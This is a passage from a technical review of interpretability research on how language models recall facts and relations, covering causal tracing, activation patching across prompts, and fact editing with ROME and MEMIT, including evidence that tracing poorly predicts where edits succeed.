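The tracing and knockout experiments used only prompts that the model completed correctly, but a model can be right without knowing the fact. For example, it might guess that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset, and Geva and colleagues also used it. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues judged that the model probably relied on such cues for 510 of the prompts, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

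They therefore built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. For exact recall, they required a well-known subject, no obvious cue in the wording, and a correct answer that stayed among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases. For heuristics, they used invented people, about whom the model could not have memorised anything. They counted an answer as a guess if it was of the right type but the model did not predict it consistently across paraphrases. They used ordinary Wikipedia sentences as a comparison.

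Causal tracing showed a clear peak in the middle MLP sublayers at the last subject token only for exact recall. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesses in equal parts, the average also showed this peak, even though two thirds of the prompts did not show it on their own. An average over correct answers can therefore show a pattern that holds for only a minority of them.

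Attention knockout also gave different results for each set. The table shows roughly how much probability GPT-2 XL's prediction lost when the final position could not attend to the subject or to the other tokens.

| | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesses | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

Blocking the subject caused no loss when the people were invented. Geva and colleagues may therefore have averaged over recall and guessing when they found losses of 60% from blocking the subject and 35% to 45% from blocking the relation. In exact recall, the subject matters more than they reported and the relation somewhat less.

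This strengthens the case for the middle MLP sublayers, because their role is clearest where the model is most plausibly recalling the fact. But the exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL contains only 191 distinct facts, rephrased to make 1,322 prompts, and the results for each set still varied with the model's confidence.

A model can move a lot of information from the subject to the final position and still get the fact wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured how much attention adds to the final position from the subject's tokens in Llama 3 8B. The contribution was large in the middle layers both for true answers and for one class of hallucinations.

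### The final position in newer models

Later studies support the broad outline of the three-step account, including in models other than transformers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found that cutting the final position off from the subject in the later middle layers also damages recall in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to follow the last two steps in Llama 3.2 3B. For a prompt such as "The official religion in Thailand is", they checked when "religion" ranked first at the final position and when "Buddhism" replaced it. At layer 16 of 28, the relation word ranked first in 43.3% of English prompts. The switch to the answer became more common from layer 15 and peaked at layer 21, about three quarters of the way up. The relation may well arrive before layer 16, because the logit lens detects it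 only once it is in the output format.

The same model usually recalls facts in English, regardless of the prompt's language. When it answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer tended to rank first around layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the very last layers. A measurement that tracks only the Japanese word would therefore place recall several layers too late.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify the relation from activations just before the model produces the object. They gave each probe five relations to choose from and five examples of each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separate outputs of the attention heads gave an accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 86.8% for the undivided vector after attention. Accuracy fell to 64.6% when the probe was given only what the heads had brought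 from the subject's last token. Most of the information about the relation must therefore reach the final position from other tokens, as the three-step account predicts, though this evidence comes only from probes.

A more direct test comes from Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, who tried to separate the request for a fact from the fact itself. They asked Qwen2.5 3B questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and recorded the vector at the final position. They took the difference between the vectors for Kenya and China and removed the part that distinguishes African, Asian and European countries in general. What was left gave a direction r for the request. They then moved the Kenya vector to China's side of that direction:

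h′ = h − 2αr

where α is the vector's distance along r from the midpoint between the two questions. If Kenya lies at +3 and China at −3, the edit moves Kenya to −3 without directly changing the measured continent information. Any later shift in the continent information must then come from the layers above. As a control, Wei and colleagues made random changes of the same size.

In Qwen, the edit changed both the answer and the continent information in later layers, but only when it was made at a layer where that information was still forming. The request direction had started to strengthen before this point. When a question named two countries and asked about one, the answer depended less on the request in later layers but still depended on the content. This resembles the step from relation transfer to extraction, although the request here specifies the country rather than the relation.

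The pattern did not hold in every model. Request and content overlapped in the middle layers of Gemma, and editing the request did not work across any sustained range of layers in Llama. Even in Qwen, the direction for a particular pair of countries still had some effect in late layers. The measure of content is also narrow, since it has only two dimensions and comes from six countries.

### How early the subject's vector is sufficient

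The largest revision concerns the subject's position. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested 2,000 facts that Llama 3.1 8B knew and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B knew. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they took the subject's vectors from a chosen layer and supplied them unchanged to every layer above. They looked for the earliest layer they could choose with the model still answering "German".

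On average, the subject's vector became good enough to keep the right answer in first place at layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, or about 14% and 22% of the way up. Both averages are below the middle layers, though for some facts the model needed 15 or even 20 layers. Causal tracing measures something different, the layer where restoring a clean vector recovers the most probability, so the two methods can give different depths without contradicting each other.

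In the same Llama model, Ravfogel and colleagues' probes, which read the answer directly from the subject's vector, worked best about 75% of the way up through the layers. The vector for "Merkel" can be enough for the model to answer "German" long before "German" is easy to read from it, because the attention heads and MLP sublayers that act at the final position can do the remaining processing.

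Hochman and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject. They gave the other layers activations taken from the subject of a different prompt, such as one about Bill Gates, and kept a layer in the set only if the answer failed without it. The sets contained several layers, with gaps between them in 33% of cases in Llama and 79% in Qwen. This is evidence against a single layer holding the fact, and they call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers simplistic and misleading.

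The vector at the end of such a path was often not enough by itself to restore the answer. When all the earlier layers held the other person's activations, supplying the finished vector to the later layers failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. Other tokens must sometimes read from the subject before its vector is complete, so enrichment and transfer overlap.

In about 80% of cases, the search also found a second set of layers that could produce the same answer. These backup paths ended much higher, at an average of layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen, well within the middle layers. When a test blocks one layer, a backup path may still produce the answer, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the blocked layer was unused.

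It is unclear whether the models use the backup paths in normal operation. The depth of these paths also depends on the intervention. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with an earlier version of the correct subject's activations instead of another person's, the backup paths ended about three to four layers later, while the depth of the main paths hardly changed.

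## Swapping concepts and relations between prompts

In the recall experiments, the model had to retrieve a fact from its weights, but a prompt can also specify the relation. A few word pairs can show that the task is to translate from French to Chinese, and a short text can state who lives in Berlin. Researchers can then use activation patching to copy activations from one prompt, the donor, into another, the recipient, that differs in the relation or the concept. Most of these studies measure the model's next word, whereas Diera and Scherp measured a probe's output.

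### Changing the language without changing the word

In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, prompts with five example translations and a sixth word to translate. The donor prompt might require translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the recipient prompt might require translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. For 200 pairs of prompts, they copied the residual stream at the final position from the donor prompt to the recipient prompt, one layer at a time.

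| Layer copied | Most likely answer | Whose word | Whose language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese | recipient's | recipient's |
| 12 to 16 | "limone" (lemon in Italian) | recipient's | donor's |
| 17 to 31 | "libro" (book in Italian) | donor's | donor's |

The middle row is the most informative because the model outputs "limone", which neither prompt asks for. It must have combined the donor's language with the recipient's word. The final position therefore holds the output language from about layer 12 (39% relative depth), but the word only from about layer 16 (52%).

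To make the opposite exchange, Dumas and colleagues copied vectors at the last token of the word to be translated. Information about the word reaches the final position over several layers, so they replaced the vectors at a chosen layer and at every layer above it. If they started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, the model gave the Chinese for "book". A patch that starts at layer 0 also replaces the vectors at all the higher layers, much like changing the word in the prompt, so its success does not show that the concept is complete at layer 0. The upper limit is more useful because it shows that the final position has the necessary information about the word by layer 16. This is also the layer where the donor's word starts to replace the original in the first experiment.

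The copied vector might represent the concept of a book independently of language, or it might represent a German word that later layers translate. Dumas and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by averaging vectors for the same concept in several languages. If each vector is the sum of a concept part c and a language part ℓ, the average over k languages is

c + (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₖ) / k

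and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are entangled, the average should be a muddle that the model cannot translate. In fact, averaging over five input languages raised the probability of the right Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts in the same languages did not, so the gain was not just a reduction in noise.

However, one of the five input languages was Chinese, so one of the averaged vectors came from the word the model had to produce, which could account for some of the gain. A second experiment avoided this problem by having the model write English definitions from averaged vectors of non-English words. The definitions were about as good as those it wrote from an ordinary prompt. This is decent evidence for a shared representation, at least of simple nouns for things one can draw. Averaging also helped in five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral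 7B.

Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro et al. (2025) found the opposite order when multilingual models recall facts, with the language coming later. Lu and colleagues' results also suggest this order, since Llama 3.2 3B tended to reach the English answer before switching to Japanese in the last layers. The order may depend on the language's role in the task. In translation, the output language acts as the relation, and in factual recall the relation also reaches the final position before the subject does. In a question about Thailand's religion, however, the language affects only the wording of the answer.

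### Keeping track of who lives where

When a text gives several facts about each of several people, the model also has to keep track of which fact belongs to whom. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied this in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. In one of their texts, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance, so "Berlin" is in cell (2, 2), for the second person and the second relation, and "Austin" is in cell (2, 1).

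A linear regression could predict both numbers almost perfectly from the vector at the city's token, using only two to five directions in the residual stream. When Dai and colleagues plotted the tokens along the best two directions, they formed a grid, with people separated along one axis and relations along the other. In Llama, the fit was best at layers 10 to 20 (about 32% to 65% relative depth) and peaked around layer 15.

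They then tested whether the model uses the grid to answer questions. Each question gives an example of the relation without naming it, roughly "Sean is to Phoenix as Jose is to what?" The right answer is "Austin". Shifting the vector for "Phoenix" in the question by one step along the relation axis should make the model treat the example as one about residence and answer "Berlin". In all five subject areas tested, such shifts lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer expected after the shift. Shifting the person's number in the question, or either number at the final position, also changed the scores as predicted. In another test, they took the vector for a city in the text and moved it around the grid. The city's score was highest when the vector was in the city's own cell and fell smoothly as the vector moved away.

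These interventions cannot have worked by directly supplying the answer, because the shift is an average difference between many tokens with neighbouring numbers and does not contain any particular city. Two of the three kinds of shift also changed a token in the question before the final position.

The evidence about depth is weaker because it comes from the regression. Dai and colleagues made their shifts only within layers 10 to 20, so their results show that the grid matters there but don't show that it matters less elsewhere. The numbers also reflect order of mention rather than meaning. A model could pass these tests by finding the second thing said about the second person, without representing the concept of residence. Random directions had little effect on the answers, but this control is as weak here as it was in Henry's study.

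### Analogies, and where they fail

In the prompt "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", the model must work out that the relation is "author of" and apply it to a new book. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 500 analogies it completed correctly with 500 it got wrong. They tried to exclude analogies that the model could complete without the first pair, and those where it lacked the facts, so a failure should reflect a problem with the analogy rather than missing knowledge.

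Attention knockout showed that the final position relies mainly on "Jane Austen" and "1984", which it reads in the middle to upper layers. To find out what the vectors at these positions contain, Lee and colleagues copied them into other prompts that lead the model to describe them in words. They distinguish attributive information, which concerns the entity itself, from relational information, here "author of". The attributive information lasted into the middle to upper layers whether or not the model solved the analogy, but the relational information was much weaker when it failed.

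It is less clear that the relation was already in the vector. The researchers got a description of the vector for "Jane Austen" by placing it after the words "Persuasion is to", so the model could have worked out "author of" from the book and the writer. But it should have been able to do this for the failed analogies too, since it also knew those facts. The gap between successful and failed analogies is therefore still some evidence that the vector held the relation, unless the failures tend to involve relations that are harder to name.

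Representing the relation is also not enough to complete an analogy. When Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair in failed analogies with a pair from a successful one, the outcome changed in at most 38.4% of cases. Patching activations to help information pass between the two pairs corrected up to 38.1% of the remaining failures. Even if both maximums came from the same model, about 38% of the original failures would remain. Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is a separate difficulty for these models, though people usually find it easy once they have identified the relation.

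### From a relation between two months to an answer

The knockout experiments on analogies blocked a fifth of the layers at a time, too many to show exactly when the model moves from the relation to the answer. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, located this step more precisely in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts say that an event runs from, say, January 13 to March 13, and that this is the same length of time as from May 13 to some other date. With the three months numbered as A, B and C, the model has to find

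interval = B − A, answer = C + interval

counting round from December to January where necessary. The prompt never states the interval. The right month was among the model's top three predictions for 85.4% of prompts.

Arora and colleagues ran the prompts with every combination of months and split the vector at the final position into parts that depend on one month, on a pair of months, or on all three together. The part for A and B is

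h(A, B) = m(A, B) − μ − h(A) − h(B)

where m(A, B) is the average vector over all values of C, μ is the average over all prompts, and h(A) and h(B) are the effects of each month alone. Take a simplified case with only two possible months, and suppose that one entry of the vector is 1 when A and B are the same and 0 when they differ. The overall average is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for either value of A and either value of B, so h(A) and h(B) are zero. The part for the pair is 0.5 when the months match and −0.5 when they do not, so it contains only the relation between them.

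In Llama's middle layers, the part that depends on months A and B is arranged by the interval between them. Removing it reduced accuracy most at layers 15 to 17 (48% to 55% relative depth). The part that depends on all three months has no clear structure until layer 17. At layer 18 it is arranged by the answer, and removing it at that layer or later sharply reduced accuracy. Removing the two-month part at layer 15 prevented the three-month part from forming later, which is good evidence that the model builds the answer from the interval.

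The parts for the other two pairs (B and C, and C and A) were also neatly arranged by the difference between their months, but removing them had almost no effect on the answer, so finding structure with a probe or plot doesn't show that the model relies on it. Control prompts suggest that this kind of structure can arise simply because two months occur in the same text.

Arora and colleagues tested whether the model uses the interval itself by swapping the average vector for one interval with the average for another. If it does, lengthening the interval by four months should move the answer by four months. The swap worked best at layers 15 to 17. After those layers, shifting the three-month part became effective instead. The interval vector is an average over every value of C, and so over every possible answer, which means it cannot carry the answer to a particular prompt. Interval vectors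 taken from prompts about hours also worked in prompts about months, even though the answers to the hour prompts were times of day.

The progression from two months to three appeared in seven models, and also with weekdays and musical notes. The researchers could test hours only in Llama models, because the other tokenizers split numbers such as 12 into digits. When they kept only the overall average and the three-month part, accuracy in the later layers unexpectedly rose above the unmodified model's. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other parts interfere with the answer. For example, the single-month parts might make the model more likely to repeat a month from the prompt. All these tasks have an exact arithmetic answer, so it is uncertain whether relations such as "author of" follow the same steps.

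### The same rule with different words

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, studied rules defined only by which words repeat. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the rule ABBA. Each prompt gives Qwen3 8B two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third example. The researchers trained probes to identify the rule from prompts in one vocabulary, then tested them on prompts in a second vocabulary with no words in common with the first. The probes read only what each layer adds to the residual stream.

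The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, where it also became harder to identify the last word of the prompt. Because the vocabularies do not overlap, a probe cannot succeed by memorizing the words or the answers. But the six rules have only three openings (AAB, ABA and ABB), so a probe that recognized just the unfinished example would be right half the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues also found that the vectors for the two vocabularies were more similar in the middle layers, but that comparison mixed rules of three and four words, and length alone could produce some of the similarity.

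The study removes layers or attention heads rather than swapping rules between prompts. Removing middle layers disturbed the later ones most. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell fastest when the researchers began by removing the heads they had identified as combining information. They measured accuracy on school mathematics problems, so the result is not evidence that the model uses the ABBA representation the probes found.

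### When a patch carries the answer

Two other studies seem to place relations in much later layers. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new item. They copied the vector at the final position from a prompt with correct examples into a prompt with the same final item but shuffled example answers. This had almost no effect through layer 14 and a visible effect at layers 15 to 20, and the effect rose steeply after layer 21. They concluded that information about the task consolidates late, and ran their main experiments at layer 30 of 32.

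The second study, *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026), tests models that process both images and text. A model sees two sample images with a shared pattern, such as small-large-small, and chooses between images A and B. One has the same pattern with new objects, and the other reuses the samples' objects but breaks the pattern. The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time, at the final position, between a prompt where A has the pattern and one where B has it. In six models, the head that most supported choosing by pattern was between 51% and 97% of the way through the layers.

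In both studies, the copied activation may carry the donor's answer instead of the relation. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token, so copying it must reproduce the donor's answer, regardless of which layer computed the relation. A curve that climbs to the last layer is therefore expected with this method and does not show that the relation is located there.

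Whether an experiment can distinguish the two depends on the choice of prompts, as this invented example shows:

| Donor prompt | Recipient prompt | Answer if the patch carries only the relation | Answer if the patch carries the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Language of France | Paris | Paris |
| Capital of Italy | Language of France | Paris | Rome |

Tang and colleagues used the first design, with the same item in both prompts, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. Dumas and colleagues used the second, in which "limone" shows that only the language has moved and "libro" shows that the whole answer has moved. If they had counted only "libro" as a success, their curve would have stayed flat until about layer 16 and then remained high through the last layer, and they would have missed that the language arrives at layer 12.

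Copying the answer explains why Tang and colleagues' curve keeps rising, but not why it starts so slowly. When both prompts contain the same item, a vector that carries only the relation should already be enough to produce the donor's answer. Such a vector may cause the effect visible at layers 15 to 20, which begins at about the depth where Arora and colleagues found the interval in use. The effect may be small because the layers above the patch can still use the shuffled examples and undo the change.

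The wording of the prompt may also matter. In a translation test by Tang and colleagues, patching again worked only in later layers. Their prompts never named the output language, so the model had to infer from the examples whether to answer in French or Spanish. Dumas and colleagues' prompts name the output language just before the answer.

Tang and colleagues also claim that the relation occupies a small subspace, meaning a limited set of directions in the residual stream. The model was right 40.0% of the time without patching and 66.0% of the time with correct examples. Copying 73 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 30 raised accuracy to 60.5%, while copying the other 4,023 had no effect. In a related test, they redirected the model from one relation to another in 58.8% of cases using the chosen subspace, but in only 2.3% using a random one of the same size and 3.3% using one fitted to an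 unrelated task.

The answer could also account for these large differences. In at least some of the experiments, Tang and colleagues found the subspace by looking for directions that vary with the output matrix's vectors for the correct answers. With only one layer left to run, moving along such directions raises the scores of those answers almost directly. The other dimensions should then have little effect, and a subspace fitted to an unrelated task should mostly favour the wrong words. The controls therefore show that the subspace is specific to these tasks, but they don't show that it contains a relation separate from the answers.

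When Tang and colleagues made the swaps layer by layer, replacing the whole vector began to redirect the model at earlier layers, in the middle of the model, than replacing the fitted subspace did. They take this to mean that the information is present before the model compresses it into a few directions. One would also expect this result if the middle layers hold the relation and later layers turn it into an answer. On either interpretation, the model has usable information about the relation well before layer 30.

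In the image study, a head that only passes on the letter "B" would look like one that recognizes the pattern. Minegishi and colleagues found earlier signs of the pattern when they compared the vectors at the last token of each image. In the lower layers, the vectors were most similar for images with the same objects. Vectors for images with the same pattern became more similar than those about 45% of the way through the layers in Qwen3.5 4B and 30% in the 9B version. The comparison measures only similarity, but it does not depend on the answer letter at the final position.

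Removing the pattern heads gives some evidence that they do more than pass on letters. When the researchers disabled the three strongest pattern heads in Gemma 4 26B, the share of choices by pattern fell from 100% to 50%, which is chance. It returned to 100% when the model reasoned in writing before answering with the heads still disabled, so other parts of the model can still produce the right letter. Removing these heads also did more damage than removing random ones on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles whose answers are coloured grids rather than letters. However, the random heads came from all depths, and late heads might matter more on any task. The pattern heads could also carry a decision that earlier layers have already made from the pattern.

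The experiments that rule out copying agree more closely on depth. In 32-layer Llama models, the output language can be swapped without swapping the word at layers 12 to 16, the interval between two months has its main effect at layers 15 to 17, and shifts in the grid of people and relations work within layers 10 to 20. All three ranges are in the middle layers, although the last one reflects where Dai and colleagues chose to intervene.

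Both of the other studies could separate the relation from the answer by changing their donor prompts. Tang and colleagues could take the vector from a prompt about a different item, as in the second row of the invented example. For the image task, the donor prompt's own correct answer should be A, but its pattern should favour image B in the recipient prompt. If the patch then changed the model's answer from A to B, it could not have done so by copying the donor's letter.

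## Editing weights as a test of where facts are stored

Meng and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that the middle MLP sublayers store facts. If so, rewriting the weights of one of these sublayers should change what the model recalls. They also conjectured that any of them could store any fact equally well. The editing method they built to test this works very well, but later experiments found that it also works in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

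### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Rank-one model editing (ROME) treats an MLP sublayer as a lookup table. The first of the sublayer's two matrices, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's vector into a longer vector k, called the key. The second matrix, W, turns the key into the sublayer's output, the value v = Wk. At the last subject token, the key identifies the Space Needle, and the value carries the information the sublayer adds about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes only W, in three steps.

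1. Find the key k\*. ROME runs the subject's name after 50 short random texts, records the key at the last subject token each time, and averages the results.
2. Find the value v\*. Gradient descent adjusts the sublayer's output at that token until the model continues the prompt with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower.
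3. Find a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and disturbs everything else as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The columns of K and V are the keys and values that the layer already stores. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The vector v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the wanted output and the current one. The matrix C = KKᵀ describes which directions the existing keys use. Nobody can list the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the change towards directions that other subjects rarely use. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

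Suppose a key has two entries and the output has one. Let W = (1, 1) and k\* = (1, 1), so the output is 2, and let the desired output be 7. Other subjects' keys mostly use the first entry, so let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), its dot product with k\* is 1.25, and Λ = 5 / 1.25 = 4. ROME adds 4 × (0.25, 1) = (1, 4) to W, which makes Ŵ = (2, 5) and the output 7. For another subject with the key (1, 0), the output rises from 1 to 2. Adding 2.5 to each entry of W would also have produced 7, but it would have raised the other subject's output to 3.5.

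Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts from CounterFact. The table shows, as percentages, how often the new answer became more probable than the old one, how often this happened with reworded prompts, and how often the true answer remained more probable in prompts about similar subjects. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three.

| | New answer | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects | Combined |
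|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the model's output about similar subjects, and the limited version often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME largely avoided both problems. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model's text described him as the inventor of the first vaccine but did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. The edits work in only one direction, though. Editing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's output for a prompt that names Seattle and asks for the city's landmark.

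Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer and at several token positions. Edits at the last subject token carried over best to reworded prompts, with a peak at layer 18 of 48, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored. But both results are averages over many facts, so the peaks could match even if tracing a particular fact didn't help predict where to edit it.

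### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME makes one edit at a time, and its performance in GPT-J had begun to decline by the 32nd edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together and divides each change among several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where the MLP sublayers had the largest role in tracing experiments.

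For each fact, MEMIT first finds a vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8. It then works upwards from layer 3. At layer l, the MLP sublayer's output should change by

(z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

where h is the current vector after layer 8. Layer 3 therefore takes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all that is left. If every layer delivered exactly its share of a gap of 12, each would contribute 2. In practice, a change in one layer alters the inputs of the next, so MEMIT measures the gap again after each step. With thousands of facts to insert, it also drops ROME's exact constraint and looks for the weights with the smallest total squared error over old and new associations.

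After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had a combined score of 85.8, compared with 50.3 for ROME applied repeatedly. Meng and colleagues found that editing more layers in the traced range improved the results, while editing late MLP sublayers or attention sublayers gave considerably worse results. These findings support editing early and middle MLP sublayers, but the experiments compared regions of the model and did not test whether each fact has its own best layer.

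### Edit success and tracing, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues ran that test on the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J. Many of the tracing peaks lay outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. They applied ROME to each fact at nine of the 28 layers and measured its success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.98 gives a score of 0.96 / 0.98, or about 98%.

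The average score was 99% at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. If edits worked by replacing a stored fact, those at layer 6 should have worked best for facts with a large tracing effect there. Instead, the correlation between edit score and tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues then tried to predict the rewrite scores from the edit layer and the tracing effect. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

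These figures make the edit layer look more informative than it is. Average scores are above 96% at every layer but the last, so most of the variance must come from the poor results there, and scores so close to the maximum leave little for tracing to predict. Reworded prompts are a better test because their scores vary more. On these prompts, the edit layer explained only 27.9% of the variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, so tracing was still nearly useless as a guide even though there was plenty of variation left to explain.

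A fact might also be spread so widely that every layer holds part of it, which would make any layer a reasonable place to edit. Hase and colleagues checked this with the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. They also found no useful relationship in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, or when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

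### Four other editing tasks

Causal tracing restores a true fact, which is a different task from inserting a false one, so Hase and colleagues designed four tasks that resemble tracing more closely. Their example prompt is about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. They tried ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning on each task, and the last column gives the largest improvement from the tracing effect across the four methods.

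| Task | What the edit does | Variance added by tracing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | makes "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | makes the answer from the noised run more likely | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | makes "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | makes "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | makes "Spain" more likely when noise obscures the subject | 3.2 |

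Tracing hardly helped with erasure, even though removing a fact seems to require knowing where it is. Only Fact Forcing showed a noticeable link with tracing. It has the same goal as Fact Amplification, so the noise added to the subject must account for the difference. With the subject obscured, an edit has to supply information that the model would normally get from the name, much as restoring a clean activation does in tracing.

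Even then, the layer mattered far more than the tracing effect. In the best case, fine-tuning on five neighbouring layers, the layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 66.6%. With ROME, tracing added only 0.3 percentage points.

### Overriding a fact without replacing it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. This is plausible because ROME's second step searches for an output that leads to "Paris" without checking whether the layer was contributing "Seattle". If layers 16 to 20 together add 3 units in favour of "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that adds 10 units in favour of "Paris" would outweigh them without changing what they add. The edit could also change the input to those layers so that they retrieve facts about Paris instead. The experiments do not distinguish these two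 mechanisms, but in both, the edit succeeds at a layer that did not hold the original fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness, which is a general behaviour rather than a stored fact. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Adding a difference-of-means direction at these heads made the answers more truthful, but doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. When they trained the best possible edit for each set, however, the random heads often worked just as well. The selected heads had seemed special because the first edit was weak, so its success was not strong evidence that the probes had found the right place. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits worked as well as fine-tuning the output weights of all the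 attention sublayers.

Causal tracing can still be right about where information passes. Hase and colleagues accept that it helped reveal the role of early and middle MLP sublayers at the last subject token, and ROME works better at that token than at others. They object to treating a successful edit as confirmation of the tracing results, because tracing measures which activations carry the information during a normal run, while editing tests where a change would alter the answer.

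Location may also matter more for how thoroughly an edit removes the old fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For facts about athletes, they used probes to find the layers where the athlete's sport rapidly becomes easier to decode, and fine-tuned only the MLP sublayers there. The old answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions than after other edits. They also returned more slowly when the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the rest. Editing components chosen by causal tracing often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

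Hase and colleagues' measures would largely miss this difference, because an edit that overrides "Seattle" and one that removes it can both make the model answer "Paris". Guo and colleagues' results suggest that knowing where the model looks up a fact can help with editing, even though causal tracing is a poor way to choose which layer to edit.

### Choosing the layer in newer models

Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) selects the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, it finds the main effects in layers 2 to 8 of 32, with a peak at layer 4, well below the middle layers.

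Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing with direct tests of MEMIT edits on groups of four layers. They used LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens in steps rather than from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in higher layers after the tracing effect had declined. These correlations compare layers after averaging over facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts at the same layer, so even the LLaDA result doesn't contradict their findings.

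Park and Jo ended up choosing layers by trial and error. The best group to edit was layers 1 to 4 in Llama 3 8B, 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5 7B, and 4 to 7 in both LLaDA and Dream. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, so further training can apparently change which layers are best to edit.

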